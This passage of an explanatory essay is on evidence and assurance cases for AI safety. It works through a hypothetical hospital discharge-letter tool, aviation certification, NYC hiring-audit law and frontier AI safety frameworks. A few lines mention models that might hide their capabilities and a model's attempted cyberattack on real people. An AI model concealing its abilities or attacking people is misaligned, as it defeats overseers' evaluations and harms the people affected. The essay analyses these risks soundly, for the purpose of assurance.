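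The way regulators divided the work made the combination harder to see. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, notes in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that focus, even though they affected MCAS. The panel also found that several risk and failure analyses looked mostly at a single change or subsystem instead of the whole aircraft.

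On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta activated MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. The NTSB also examined the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew met the same fault. None of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed, though the crew on the previous flight eventually switched off the automatic stabiliser movement and landed safely.

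Boeing had taken its assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its models, and the international panel found no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design* (2019) reports that the investigators also blamed Lion Air's maintenance and pilots and a company that had supplied a component. Still, the "major" category depended partly on the assumption that crews would recognise the fault within seconds while several other alarms were going off. If someone had written that assumption beside the category and asked for the evidence, the ten-second result would have been an obvious objection.

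### What makes a register live

Defenders of registers can accept all of this and reply that a good argument for safety has to start from a list of what could go wrong. That is right. Nobody can argue that the hospital has controlled the hazards of its letter tool without first saying what they are, and each entry can become a claim that somebody supports with evidence. The engineers at Macondo might have examined their barriers more closely if the register had contained a blowout. The usefulness of this raw material depends on whether people keep working on it, and the chief pharmacist could turn her entry into something like this:

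| | As filed | As a live entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong dose in a letter | A wrong dose reaches a family doctor in a signed letter |
| Size | 1 × 3 = 3 | Fewer than five a year, in 50,000 letters |
| Assumption | None stated | Clinicians catch at least eight wrong doses in ten, including at the end of a night shift |
| Evidence | None stated | An exercise with planted errors, and a monthly check of signed letters |
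| When to reassess | Annual review | The supplier changes the model, the tool moves to another ward, or anyone finds a wrong dose in a signed letter |
| Owner's authority | Not stated | Can stop a ward from using the tool |

The live entry could still be wrong, but a ward sister who reads it can object that night staff catch far fewer than eight in ten. The conditions for reassessment matter most for AI, because a supplier can change a model overnight. Reviews triggered by such changes, rather than held annually, would also have suited the Boeing 737 MAX, where the important change came in March 2016.

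Someone who doesn't know the system can check whether a register is in active use. The medical director could see whether any entries changed after the last few changes to the tool and the last few mistakes that staff reported. If none did, the register probably plays no part in decisions. Other warning signs are that no new risk has appeared for months, or that serious entries have stayed open for years, as some hazards did in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

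Reviewing 20 entries this way for 15 minutes each would take a group five hours a month, and the pharmacist has other work. The hospital could do all this only for the handful of risks that could kill somebody, and leave the broken printer with just its score of 2 × 1.

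## What policies and certificates are evidence of

The chief pharmacist's entry for wrong doses depends on a rule in the hospital's AI policy that a clinician who treated the patient must read and sign every draft. The medical director has read the policy, but it is evidence only that the rule exists. To conclude that the tool is safe on her wards, she also has to believe that staff follow the rule and that following it catches enough errors.

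| Link in the chain | Evidence the hospital could collect |
|---|---|
| The rule exists | The policy document, in its current version |
| People follow it | Logs of how long each draft stayed open before someone signed it, and visits to the wards at night |
| It works | The exercise with planted errors |
| The tool is safe in this use | A count of serious errors in signed letters, compared with the claim of less than one in 10,000 |

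Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 40 of the 50,000 letters it drafts each year, and clinicians who read a draft properly catch nine errors in ten. If everyone follows the rule, about four errors a year reach patients, just within the claim. If staff sign one letter in five without reading it, the number rises to about 11, eight of them from the unread letters, even though the policy document is the same.

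Hospitals still need policies. New doctors can't follow a rule that nobody has given them, and without a written rule nobody could call signing a letter in four seconds a breach. The director would be right to worry if the hospital had no policy, so having one makes it somewhat more likely that clinicians check the letters. But the director could find out whether they do in an afternoon by looking at the signature logs. The hospital could also have the software prevent anyone from signing a draft without opening it, though a tired doctor can still open a letter and not read it.

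### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate in the hospital's folder is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct and review its work. An auditor might ask whether a supplier assesses risks before each release, who signs off the assessment, and what happens to complaints. The certificate means the auditor found that the organisation's arrangements met the standard. It does not cover the safety of any product, and the auditor may never have seen a discharge letter.

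Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, list ISO/IEC 42001 among the guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. They also draw on a distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what the AI system can do and how it behaves. They want assessors to do both, because either one alone gives an incomplete picture. Their method assumes that good processes lead to better systems. They call this premise widely accepted, but acknowledge that testing it rigorously would take long studies across several fields.

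The premise is plausible, since a supplier that follows up complaints will probably fix more faults than one that ignores them. But one certificate could cover both the letter tool and a much worse product from the same company, and it would remain valid if the supplier replaced the model. The director should check whose management system the auditor examined and which activities the certificate covers. If the system is the supplier's, the certificate is not evidence that the hospital's own doctors read the drafts.

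### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

When the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, BP had a 582-page plan for oil spills across the Gulf of Mexico and an additional 52-page plan for the Deepwater Horizon rig. The federal government had approved both before BP drilled the well.

CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate* reported errors that the Associated Press found in the plans. BP listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals under "sensitive biological resources", although none of them live near the Gulf. It named Professor Peter Lutz as a national wildlife expert, although he had died in 2005, four years before the date of the plan. The names and phone numbers of several marine life specialists at a Texas university were wrong, and the numbers for the Louisiana and Florida offices that deal with stranded marine mammals were out of service.

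These mistakes did not cause the spill, and correct phone numbers would have saved the responders a few hours at most. They matter because anyone could have found them by phoning the people on the list or showing the list of animals to a local fisherman. If nobody had done that, there was little reason to trust the parts of the plan that were harder to check. According to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the regional plan also contained no information on how to cope with a blowout in deep water, a worse gap that correcting the names and numbers would not have filled.

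The sociologist Lee Clarke had studied plans of this kind, for huge oil spills and nuclear disasters, a decade earlier. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations write them largely to convince the public, and often themselves, that they can control events for which nobody has relevant experience. On his account, the officials who approve such a plan need not be lazy or dishonest. They have no successful clean-up of that size to compare it with, so they judge whether it looks like a proper plan.

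### Reassurance without information

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) names the more general problem of probative blindness, in which an activity gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The paper distinguishes work that makes a system safer, such as adding a backup, from work that finds out how safe it is and work that demonstrates its safety to others. Regulators usually assume that an activity able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger, and the activity is probatively blind when that assumption fails.

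The label applies to a particular piece of work by particular people, so the same kind of hazard review can be informative in one company and uninformative in another. It can also apply to work done with great effort. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA put a great deal of effort into safety analysis, but its staff were very reluctant to believe that they had found a real problem.

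Rae and Alexander identify the phenomenon by checking whether the activity changed what decision-makers believed, because usually only hindsight shows whether the belief was correct. But a careful inspection of a sound bridge also leaves everybody's opinion unchanged, and it is still evidence if it would have come out differently had the bridge been cracked. If it would have come out the same, its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of a clean test on a model that recognises every test.

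Before her staff carry out a review, the director can therefore ask what result would lead the hospital to stop using the tool. If nobody can name one, the review is unlikely to be worth the time. She can also plant faults in documents, as the pharmacist did in letters. For example, before the next annual review of the AI policy, she could put a retired colleague's name in the committee's copy and see whether anyone objects.

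### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing that figure.

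For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, as a determined job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The rules cover a tool only in certain cases, such as when the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or has an audit it prefers not to show. The researchers call this "null compliance".

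The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing, since the city's fines are small compared with the cost of a discrimination case built on the employer's own figures. The good results may therefore partly reflect who chose to publish.

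For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues reviewed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the result a lot. Suppose the tool in the example above had also processed 50 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and it rejected every one, it would have advanced 40 women out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Under this extreme assumption, applied to each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

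Some of the audits had little connection to actual hiring. The law lets employers pool data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Where real data was scarce, auditors could use test data, and some generated applicants' scores at random. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though clients would be unlikely to publish a failure.

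New York State's Comptroller later checked how well the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. They also phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

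The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, although a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most never reach the department. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the two accounts agree on the main findings. None of this shows whether hiring in New York has become fairer, and Wright and colleagues thought the law's design made it impossible for researchers to find out.

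### Scoring the safety frameworks of AI developers

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies lost marks for vague wording, such as saying they "may consider" a pause. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

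The criteria describe an ideal, so low scores are not surprising in a young industry. A more informative figure is the 54% that an imaginary company would score if it copied, for each criterion, the best provision any of the 12 companies had already adopted.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses a panel of seven experts who give letter grades. Its section on safety frameworks can be compared with the earlier scores for the five companies that appear in both and have published a framework:

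| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The rankings are nearly the same, although the companies had revised some of the documents in between. This suggests that the scorers could tell a detailed framework from a thin one, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, and checked whether a company had described a process, not how good the process was. They point out that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. The group also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

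The institute's panel considered companies' answers to a survey, among other evidence beyond documents, but it had to assume that official reports were true. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, it concluded that reassuring public statements made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

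Even the existence of a rule, the easiest link in the chain to prove, can be temporary. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the fixed safety levels in its policy with a requirement to make a strong argument that its models are safe. This appears to be what supporters of assurance cases recommend, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company decides what counts as a strong argument and can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. He thinks the main purpose of the old levels was to make the company keep its word or admit that it hadn't.

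The best defence of written commitments follows from that objection. Outsiders could see these companies retreat because their earlier pledges were on paper. A company that had promised nothing could have made the same decisions without anyone noticing. Developers could make old and new pledges easier to compare by publishing a list of changes with reasons. Without one, as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

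A company might also keep a pledge that fails to prevent harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, noted that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined catastrophe as something a single model directly causes. Several models could cause a disaster together while each stayed within the policy's limits.

### Why a prescribed process works for airliner software

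Airliner software seems to contradict much of this. Manufacturers get it approved largely by following a prescribed process, and the safety record is excellent. According to Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015), compliance with the standard DO-178B was the main route to approval for about two decades. Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011. The worse the possible consequences of a failure, the more the standard requires. For the most critical software, engineers trace every requirement to the code and to tests, independent colleagues review the work, and the team measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Nobody has to write an argument that these steps make the software safe enough, and DO-178B included little or no explanation of why any particular step should help. If that works for aircraft, why should the director want an argument for a tool that writes letters?

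Unlike the hospital's AI policy, DO-178C requires a company to produce reviews, tests and traces of the particular software that will fly, which the regulator can inspect. These records are evidence that people followed the rules and, to some extent, that the rules worked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the organisation and contains nothing comparable about a product. The success of DO-178C is therefore a good reason to keep thorough, product-specific records, but it gives little support for trusting policies.

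Another explanation is that the standard rests on an argument that its drafters never wrote down. Holloway's paper describes a project to reconstruct that argument, which the US aviation regulator and NASA sponsored from 2012. The reconstruction is useful even if a clever person could find an argument for any process that has turned out well, because it lets people check whether the premises hold for a new kind of system. One premise must be that engineers can write down what the software should do and point to the code that does it. Programmers can do this for a flight control function, but they can't point to the lines of a language model that make it mention a penicillin allergy, because that behaviour comes from training. A test could exercise all of the code that runs the model and reveal almost nothing about which letters it gets wrong.

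Aircraft designs are also fairly stable. Engineers reuse functions that have flown for years in conditions they understand, so experience with one model is relevant to the next. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the limits of that experience. In both accidents, the software responded to a faulty sensor reading as Boeing had specified, so checking it against its specification could not have revealed the problem. AI systems are much less stable than aircraft designs. By thezvi's estimate, a developer may release a new model every two months.

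Aviation has also had decades to learn from accidents. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, and regulators change the rules for everyone. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why this may not carry over to frontier AI. Some harms could be irreversible or global, capabilities may grow faster than safeguards, models might hide what they can do, and competition pressures developers to hurry. These are good reasons to doubt that frontier AI developers can wait for accidents to learn from. They apply much less to discharge letters, where mistakes are fairly frequent, mostly reversible and limited to one patient at a time. Hospitals could learn from these mistakes much as airlines do, if they reported them to a common database and suppliers had to act on the reports.

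Nobody can credit aviation's safety record to the software standard DO-178C alone, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, and new types enter service a few at a time. Researchers have trouble measuring what the standard itself contributes because company data is confidential.

The hospital could still use this method for the parts of its system that resemble aircraft software, such as the program that compares doses with the prescribing record. A pharmacist can write that program's requirements on a page or two, a programmer can trace each one to the code, and the program rarely needs to change. If its developers had followed something like DO-178C, the pharmacist would have much better grounds for being 82% confident that it has no dangerous fault. She would learn very little about the language model from the same process.

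## How an assurance case links evidence to a use

Good records for the dose-checking program would settle one small part of the medical director's decision. The test letters, risk register, policy and certificate in her folder concern other parts, and she can't add them up, because a count of clean drafts and a certificate about an organisation are evidence of different things. An assurance case fits each of them into one argument. Its author starts with a claim about the tool in use, divides it into smaller claims until some piece of evidence can support or contradict each one, and explains how each claim follows from the claims or evidence beneath it.

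### Claims, arguments and evidence

The consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a widely used notation for assurance cases. In a CAE diagram, the main claim is at the top, the evidence is at the bottom and the arguments are in between. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues note in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019) that the main claim is usually too vague to test, so whoever writes the case has to break it down into claims that evidence can support or refute.

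Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed real cases and derived a small set of standard steps for getting from one layer to the next. There are five:

| Building block | What the step does | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The tool is safe enough" becomes "fewer than one letter in 10,000 carries a serious error to the family doctor" |
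| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The claim for the whole year becomes one claim for normal running and one for the days after something changes |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a claim from others by arithmetic or logic | The rate of errors that get through is the rate in drafts times the share that clinicians miss |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent | A claim about next year's drafts becomes a claim about the test drafts |
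| Evidence incorporation | Rests a claim directly on evidence | "Reviewers found no serious error in 520 drafts" rests on the reviewers' forms |

A step usually needs a side-claim, an extra statement that must be true for the step to work. The substitution in the table, for example, works only if the test drafts resemble next year's, which is the correspondence claim that caused so much trouble with chatbots and sepsis alerts. Side-claims are easy to leave out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits them to keep its outlines short, but says that a real case would have to state and justify them.

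Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, distinguish a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. The hospital's measured claim is that reviewers found no serious error in 520 drafts, which anyone can check against the forms. The useful claim is that the tool makes serious errors in fewer than 0.57% of drafts on these wards. Someone could accept the forms and still reject the useful claim, perhaps because the test patients were younger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that a theory outside the case can justify a substitution, and that industry committees might standardise such theories. A hospital could then cite an agreed theory of when test letters may stand in for real ones, and would only have to show that it met the conditions.

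The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that people move from facts to a claim by relying on a warrant, a general rule that permits the move. Someone who reasons "a clinician signed this letter, so it is right" relies on the warrant that letters signed by clinicians are generally right. People seldom state their warrants, and the arguments and side-claims in CAE are largely a way of making them do so.

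Engineers at the University of York developed a similar method, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s, and the current reference is the third version of SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN uses "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence, and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The choice of notation hardly matters to the director, because both notations let an author draw a claim with its support directly underneath and no argument between them. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, this is permissible if the approach is straightforward or the readers understand it well.

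### The hospital's case, claim by claim

Suppose the adult medical wards send 20,000 of the hospital's 50,000 letters a year. The fallback, if the tool fails or someone withdraws it, is that doctors write letters themselves from a template. The case could then consist of eight claims, of which the last three are side-claims:

| | Claim | Support | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For one year, fewer than one in 10,000 letters that the tool drafts for the adult medical wards, and that a clinician who treated the patient reads and signs, carry a serious error to the family doctor | Follows from 2 and 3, if 6 is true | |
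| 2 | The rate stays below that limit in normal running | Follows from 4 and 5, if 8 is true | |
| 3 | If the model changes or a safeguard fails, the wards return to the template before extra errors break the limit | The certificate, if it covers how the supplier announces updates | Notice of every update, and a rehearsal of the return to the template |
| 4 | The tool makes a serious error in fewer than 6.2 of every 10,000 drafts on these wards | The 520 test letters, if 7 is true | Several thousand more drafts |
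| 5 | Clinicians under normal workload catch at least 84% of the serious errors in drafts | The policy, which shows only that the rule exists | Any evidence that they do |
| 6 | Serious errors have no other route to family doctors | The register of 20 risks | A search along the whole path of a letter |
| 7 | The test drafts resemble the wards' drafts, came from the same version of the model, and went to reviewers who would recognise a serious error | None | A record of the version, and a check on the reviewers |
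| 8 | Clinicians are no worse at catching errors in the letters where the tool errs most | None | A comparison of long and short letters |

The limits in claims 4 and 5 fit together because, if 10,000 drafts contain 6.2 errors and clinicians miss 16% of them, 0.99 errors remain in 10,000 letters.

Everything in the folder now has a place in the case, though mostly a smaller one than its title suggests. The register is some evidence for claim 6, because it shows that people looked for other dangers. The certificate can at most help support claim 3. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives such audits a similarly minor role, listing them as indirect evidence that a developer's staff tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities in tests.

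The evidence now in the folder does not support claim 1. The 520 clean letters support an upper bound of about 57 serious errors in 10,000 drafts. If the director assumes that clinicians catch nine in ten of these errors, up to 5.7 in 10,000 would still get through, which is nearly six times the permitted rate, and nothing in the folder supports that assumption. To support claim 1 without testing more drafts, she would have to show that clinicians catch more than 98% of serious errors.

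Published studies suggest that human checking is unlikely to catch every error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of a tool for emergency doctors, auditors found that one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A missing penicillin allergy is an omission of this kind.

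Suppose the hospital runs the background trial and the planted-error exercise on a larger scale. Over about four months, reviewers spend 1,000 hours reading 6,000 background drafts and find no serious errors. The pharmacist plants 200 errors across ordinary day, night and weekend shifts. Clinicians know that such checks happen but not when, and they catch 180 of the 200.

Both results come from samples, so the director needs a cautious limit for each. If she wants 95% confidence overall, she can allow a 2.5% chance of being wrong on each. The 6,000 clean drafts then support a limit of 6.15 serious errors in 10,000, and the 180 catches support a miss rate of at most about 15%:

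6.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.92 serious errors in 10,000 letters

Claim 2 holds on these numbers, but narrowly. If clinicians had caught 170 of the planted errors instead of 180, the cautious miss rate would be about 21% and the result 1.3 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit. The result would also exceed the limit, at 1.15 in 10,000, if the reviewers recognised only four in five serious errors. The 95% covers only chance variation in the two samples. The calculation treats claims 7 and 8 as certain, and claim 8 in particular may well be false, because both the tool and a tired doctor probably have the most trouble with long letters for patients on fourteen medicines. Goemans and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own template, which treats each supported claim as true, and they suggest giving every claim a probability and carrying these up through the structure. The hospital could do that, but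 its probability for claim 8 would be a guess until someone compared the letters.

The invented tool is also very good. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (2026) describes a pilot in which reviewers read 356 notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could do serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The pilot was small and involved a different task. But if the hospital's tool did as badly, clinicians who missed 15% of the errors would let through about 80 such notes in every 10,000, and no plausible improvement in their reading would be enough to support the claim.

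Claim 3 leaves little margin. The limit allows an average of two serious errors a year in 20,000 letters, and the cautious figure for normal running is already 1.85. If the supplier updated the model and the new version made a serious error in 1% of drafts, then at about 55 letters a day and a miss rate of 15%, the remaining 0.15 would be gone in less than two days. A monthly check of signed letters would come too late. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that applications often depend on another company's model, which that company may update outside the control of whoever runs the application. The hospital therefore needs a contract that fixes the version, or at least gives enough notice to test a new one.

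Claim 1 covers only letters that the tool drafts, so it holds automatically once doctors go back to the template. Patients may be no safer, though, since doctors also make mistakes. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the AI had written. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' versions and 85.3% of the AI's. The director should find out how often her own doctors' letters contain serious errors. If the rate were one in 1,000, a tool that narrowly failed claim 1 would still be an improvement, and she would have reason to reconsider the limit.

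### A published case with a step missing

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the institute now called AISI, wrote a template that a developer could fill in to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. They call this an inability argument. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks that people already understand, and novel ones, which don't.

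For conventional attacks, the developer first describes a scenario, for example that the model helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. That scenario is hard to test directly, so the template substitutes a claim about puzzles in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. If non-experts with the model score below the level of an apprentice, and the puzzles are a fair stand-in for real attacks, the scenario is not a concern. The template lists the assumption that the puzzles are a fair stand-in as a side-claim and proposes evidence for it, such as expert opinion and experiments that measure how people at each skill level do without the model.

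Feakins and colleagues found the fault in the other branch, where no argument connects claim C2.2 to the evidence directly beneath it. As they quote it, the claim is that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The three items of evidence are that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a protocol for revising the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

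Adelard's rule lets a writer leave out the argument when the reasoning is obvious, but here it isn't. The evidence concerns what the developer would do after a new kind of attack appeared, while the claim is that the system poses no risk of one. The missing argument would have to be roughly that the developer notices the attack and takes the system offline before the harm becomes unacceptable. People can test that claim about timing. If the developer takes two weeks to notice an attack and a day to shut the system down, an attack that does unacceptable harm within three days defeats the argument.

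Goemans and colleagues recognized much of this. Next to the claim they list two defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break the step if true. One is that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and the other is that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They also point out that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, because people can copy it. However, they did not weaken the claim to account for these problems. The three items could support a weaker claim, such as "If a new kind of attack appears, the developer will detect it and shut down access within a day." A separate claim could then address how much harm an attack might do in a day.

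The way the template divides the risk makes the gap more serious. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for the side-claim that the two categories cover every attack, because it is logically true. But it is true only because "novel" includes any attack nobody has thought of, so the least understood part of the risk falls in the branch that has no argument. The hospital would make the same mistake if it divided errors into "wrong doses" and "other errors" and supported its claim about other errors with a copy of its AI policy.

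They present the template as a proof of concept and expect such cases to expose specific points of disagreement. This case exposed one, since Feakins and colleagues could identify the faulty step by its number in the diagram. Their criticism of AI safety cases goes well beyond that step.

### Whether to assure the model or its use

The template covers a model, while the hospital's case also covers a signature, a template and a set of wards. Researchers disagree about how much an assurance case should cover. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call the two positions "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and favour the second.

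Their main reason is that nobody knows exactly how a large language model works, which would also be an obstacle for a standard like DO-178C. Secondary training teaches the model to suppress harmful and useless answers, but it can't remove them all because there are huge numbers of rare defects. They also hold that hazards depend on use. Once a system has a specific purpose, people can list the harms it might do, decide how rare each should be, and design the rest of the system accordingly. They would therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with guards, which are separate checks that can block or correct what it does. Where possible, a guard should be simple enough for engineers to assure in the usual way.

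The hospital's dose-checking program is a guard of this kind, and the case has not yet counted its effect. Suppose that half of all serious errors in drafts are wrong doses, that the program stops 19 in 20 of them, and that clinicians catch wrong doses and other serious errors equally well. The result then falls from 0.92 to about 0.48 in 10,000, and the claim still holds even if the reviewers recognise only four in five serious errors. Including the program in the case makes the claim much safer, although the hospital has learned nothing new about the language model.

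Guards have limits too, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge some of them. The dose program can't detect that a letter has left out a fall on the ward, and any program that could would probably need AI. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking the output of language models will often involve more AI, which then needs some assurance of its own. People are unreliable guards as well. Their longer report describes automation bias, the tendency of supervisors to trust an automatic system completely, though supervisors may also ignore the system. If clinicians know that a program has checked the doses, they may read less closely, and the catch rate of 180 in 200 would no longer apply to them.

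Those who want to assure the model itself start from the developer's position. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case for a system released to the public for open-ended use by many people. Such a system has no wards, no signature and no fixed list of hazards, and the developer has to decide whether to release it before knowing what people will do with it. Some of the worst harms would come from a model that works well for the wrong person, such as a criminal who wants help with an attack and won't install a guard. An inability argument deals with this because it applies "even absent any safeguards", according to Goemans and colleagues, who consider it the simplest and best understood kind of argument.

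An inability argument fails once the model gains the ability in question. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments. After Mythos 5's attempted cyberattack on real people, it would be hard to argue that such a model lacks the ability. A developer then has to rely on claims about safeguards, which make the case depend again on the model's surroundings, or on claims that the model will not misuse its abilities, which behavioural tests are poorly suited to supporting.

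The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of cases that rely to different degrees on the model's good behaviour. They accept that general-purpose AI needs some assurance independent of any application, and suggest that it should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single product, since so many products depend on it. Whether to assure the model or its use seems to depend mostly on who has to make the decision. The hospital should assure the use, because it controls its wards but can inspect almost nothing inside the model. A developer about to release a model for anyone to download has to make a case about the model itself, because it will control nothing after release.

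Habli and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a structure that includes both kinds of argument. They observe that most work on frontier AI safety cases focuses on a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting, while earlier work examined AI in a specific use. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument links a safety argument for the model to one for the wider system, and links both to an argument about ethics.

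For models trained for one purpose, the York researchers' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), adds a step that the hospital's case lacks. It starts from the safety requirement that the system places on the model and requires a justification of the data used to train and test the model. Because clinicians miss up to 15% of errors, the hospital requires fewer than about 6.7 serious errors in 10,000 drafts. Somebody should then show that the data include enough patients on fourteen medicines to make that figure believable. The hospital can do this for its test drafts, but only the supplier knows what data the model was trained on.

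The ethics argument adds a question about who bears the risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 letters are for patients who speak little English, and one serious error a year gets through, always in one of those letters. The wards comfortably meet claim 1, at one error in 20,000 letters, but those patients face a rate of one in 1,000. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, so the hospital would need a separate claim for each group it has reason to worry about.

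Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give the people responsible for a system's risks access to the material behind their assurance, and to allow additional outside checks. The hospital would then receive the model's version number, the results of the supplier's own tests on long and complicated records, and a warning before each update. If the supplier refuses, the director can still test the drafts herself, but she would have to repeat the 1,000 hours of reading whenever she suspected the model had changed.

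## How an argument is challenged and kept current

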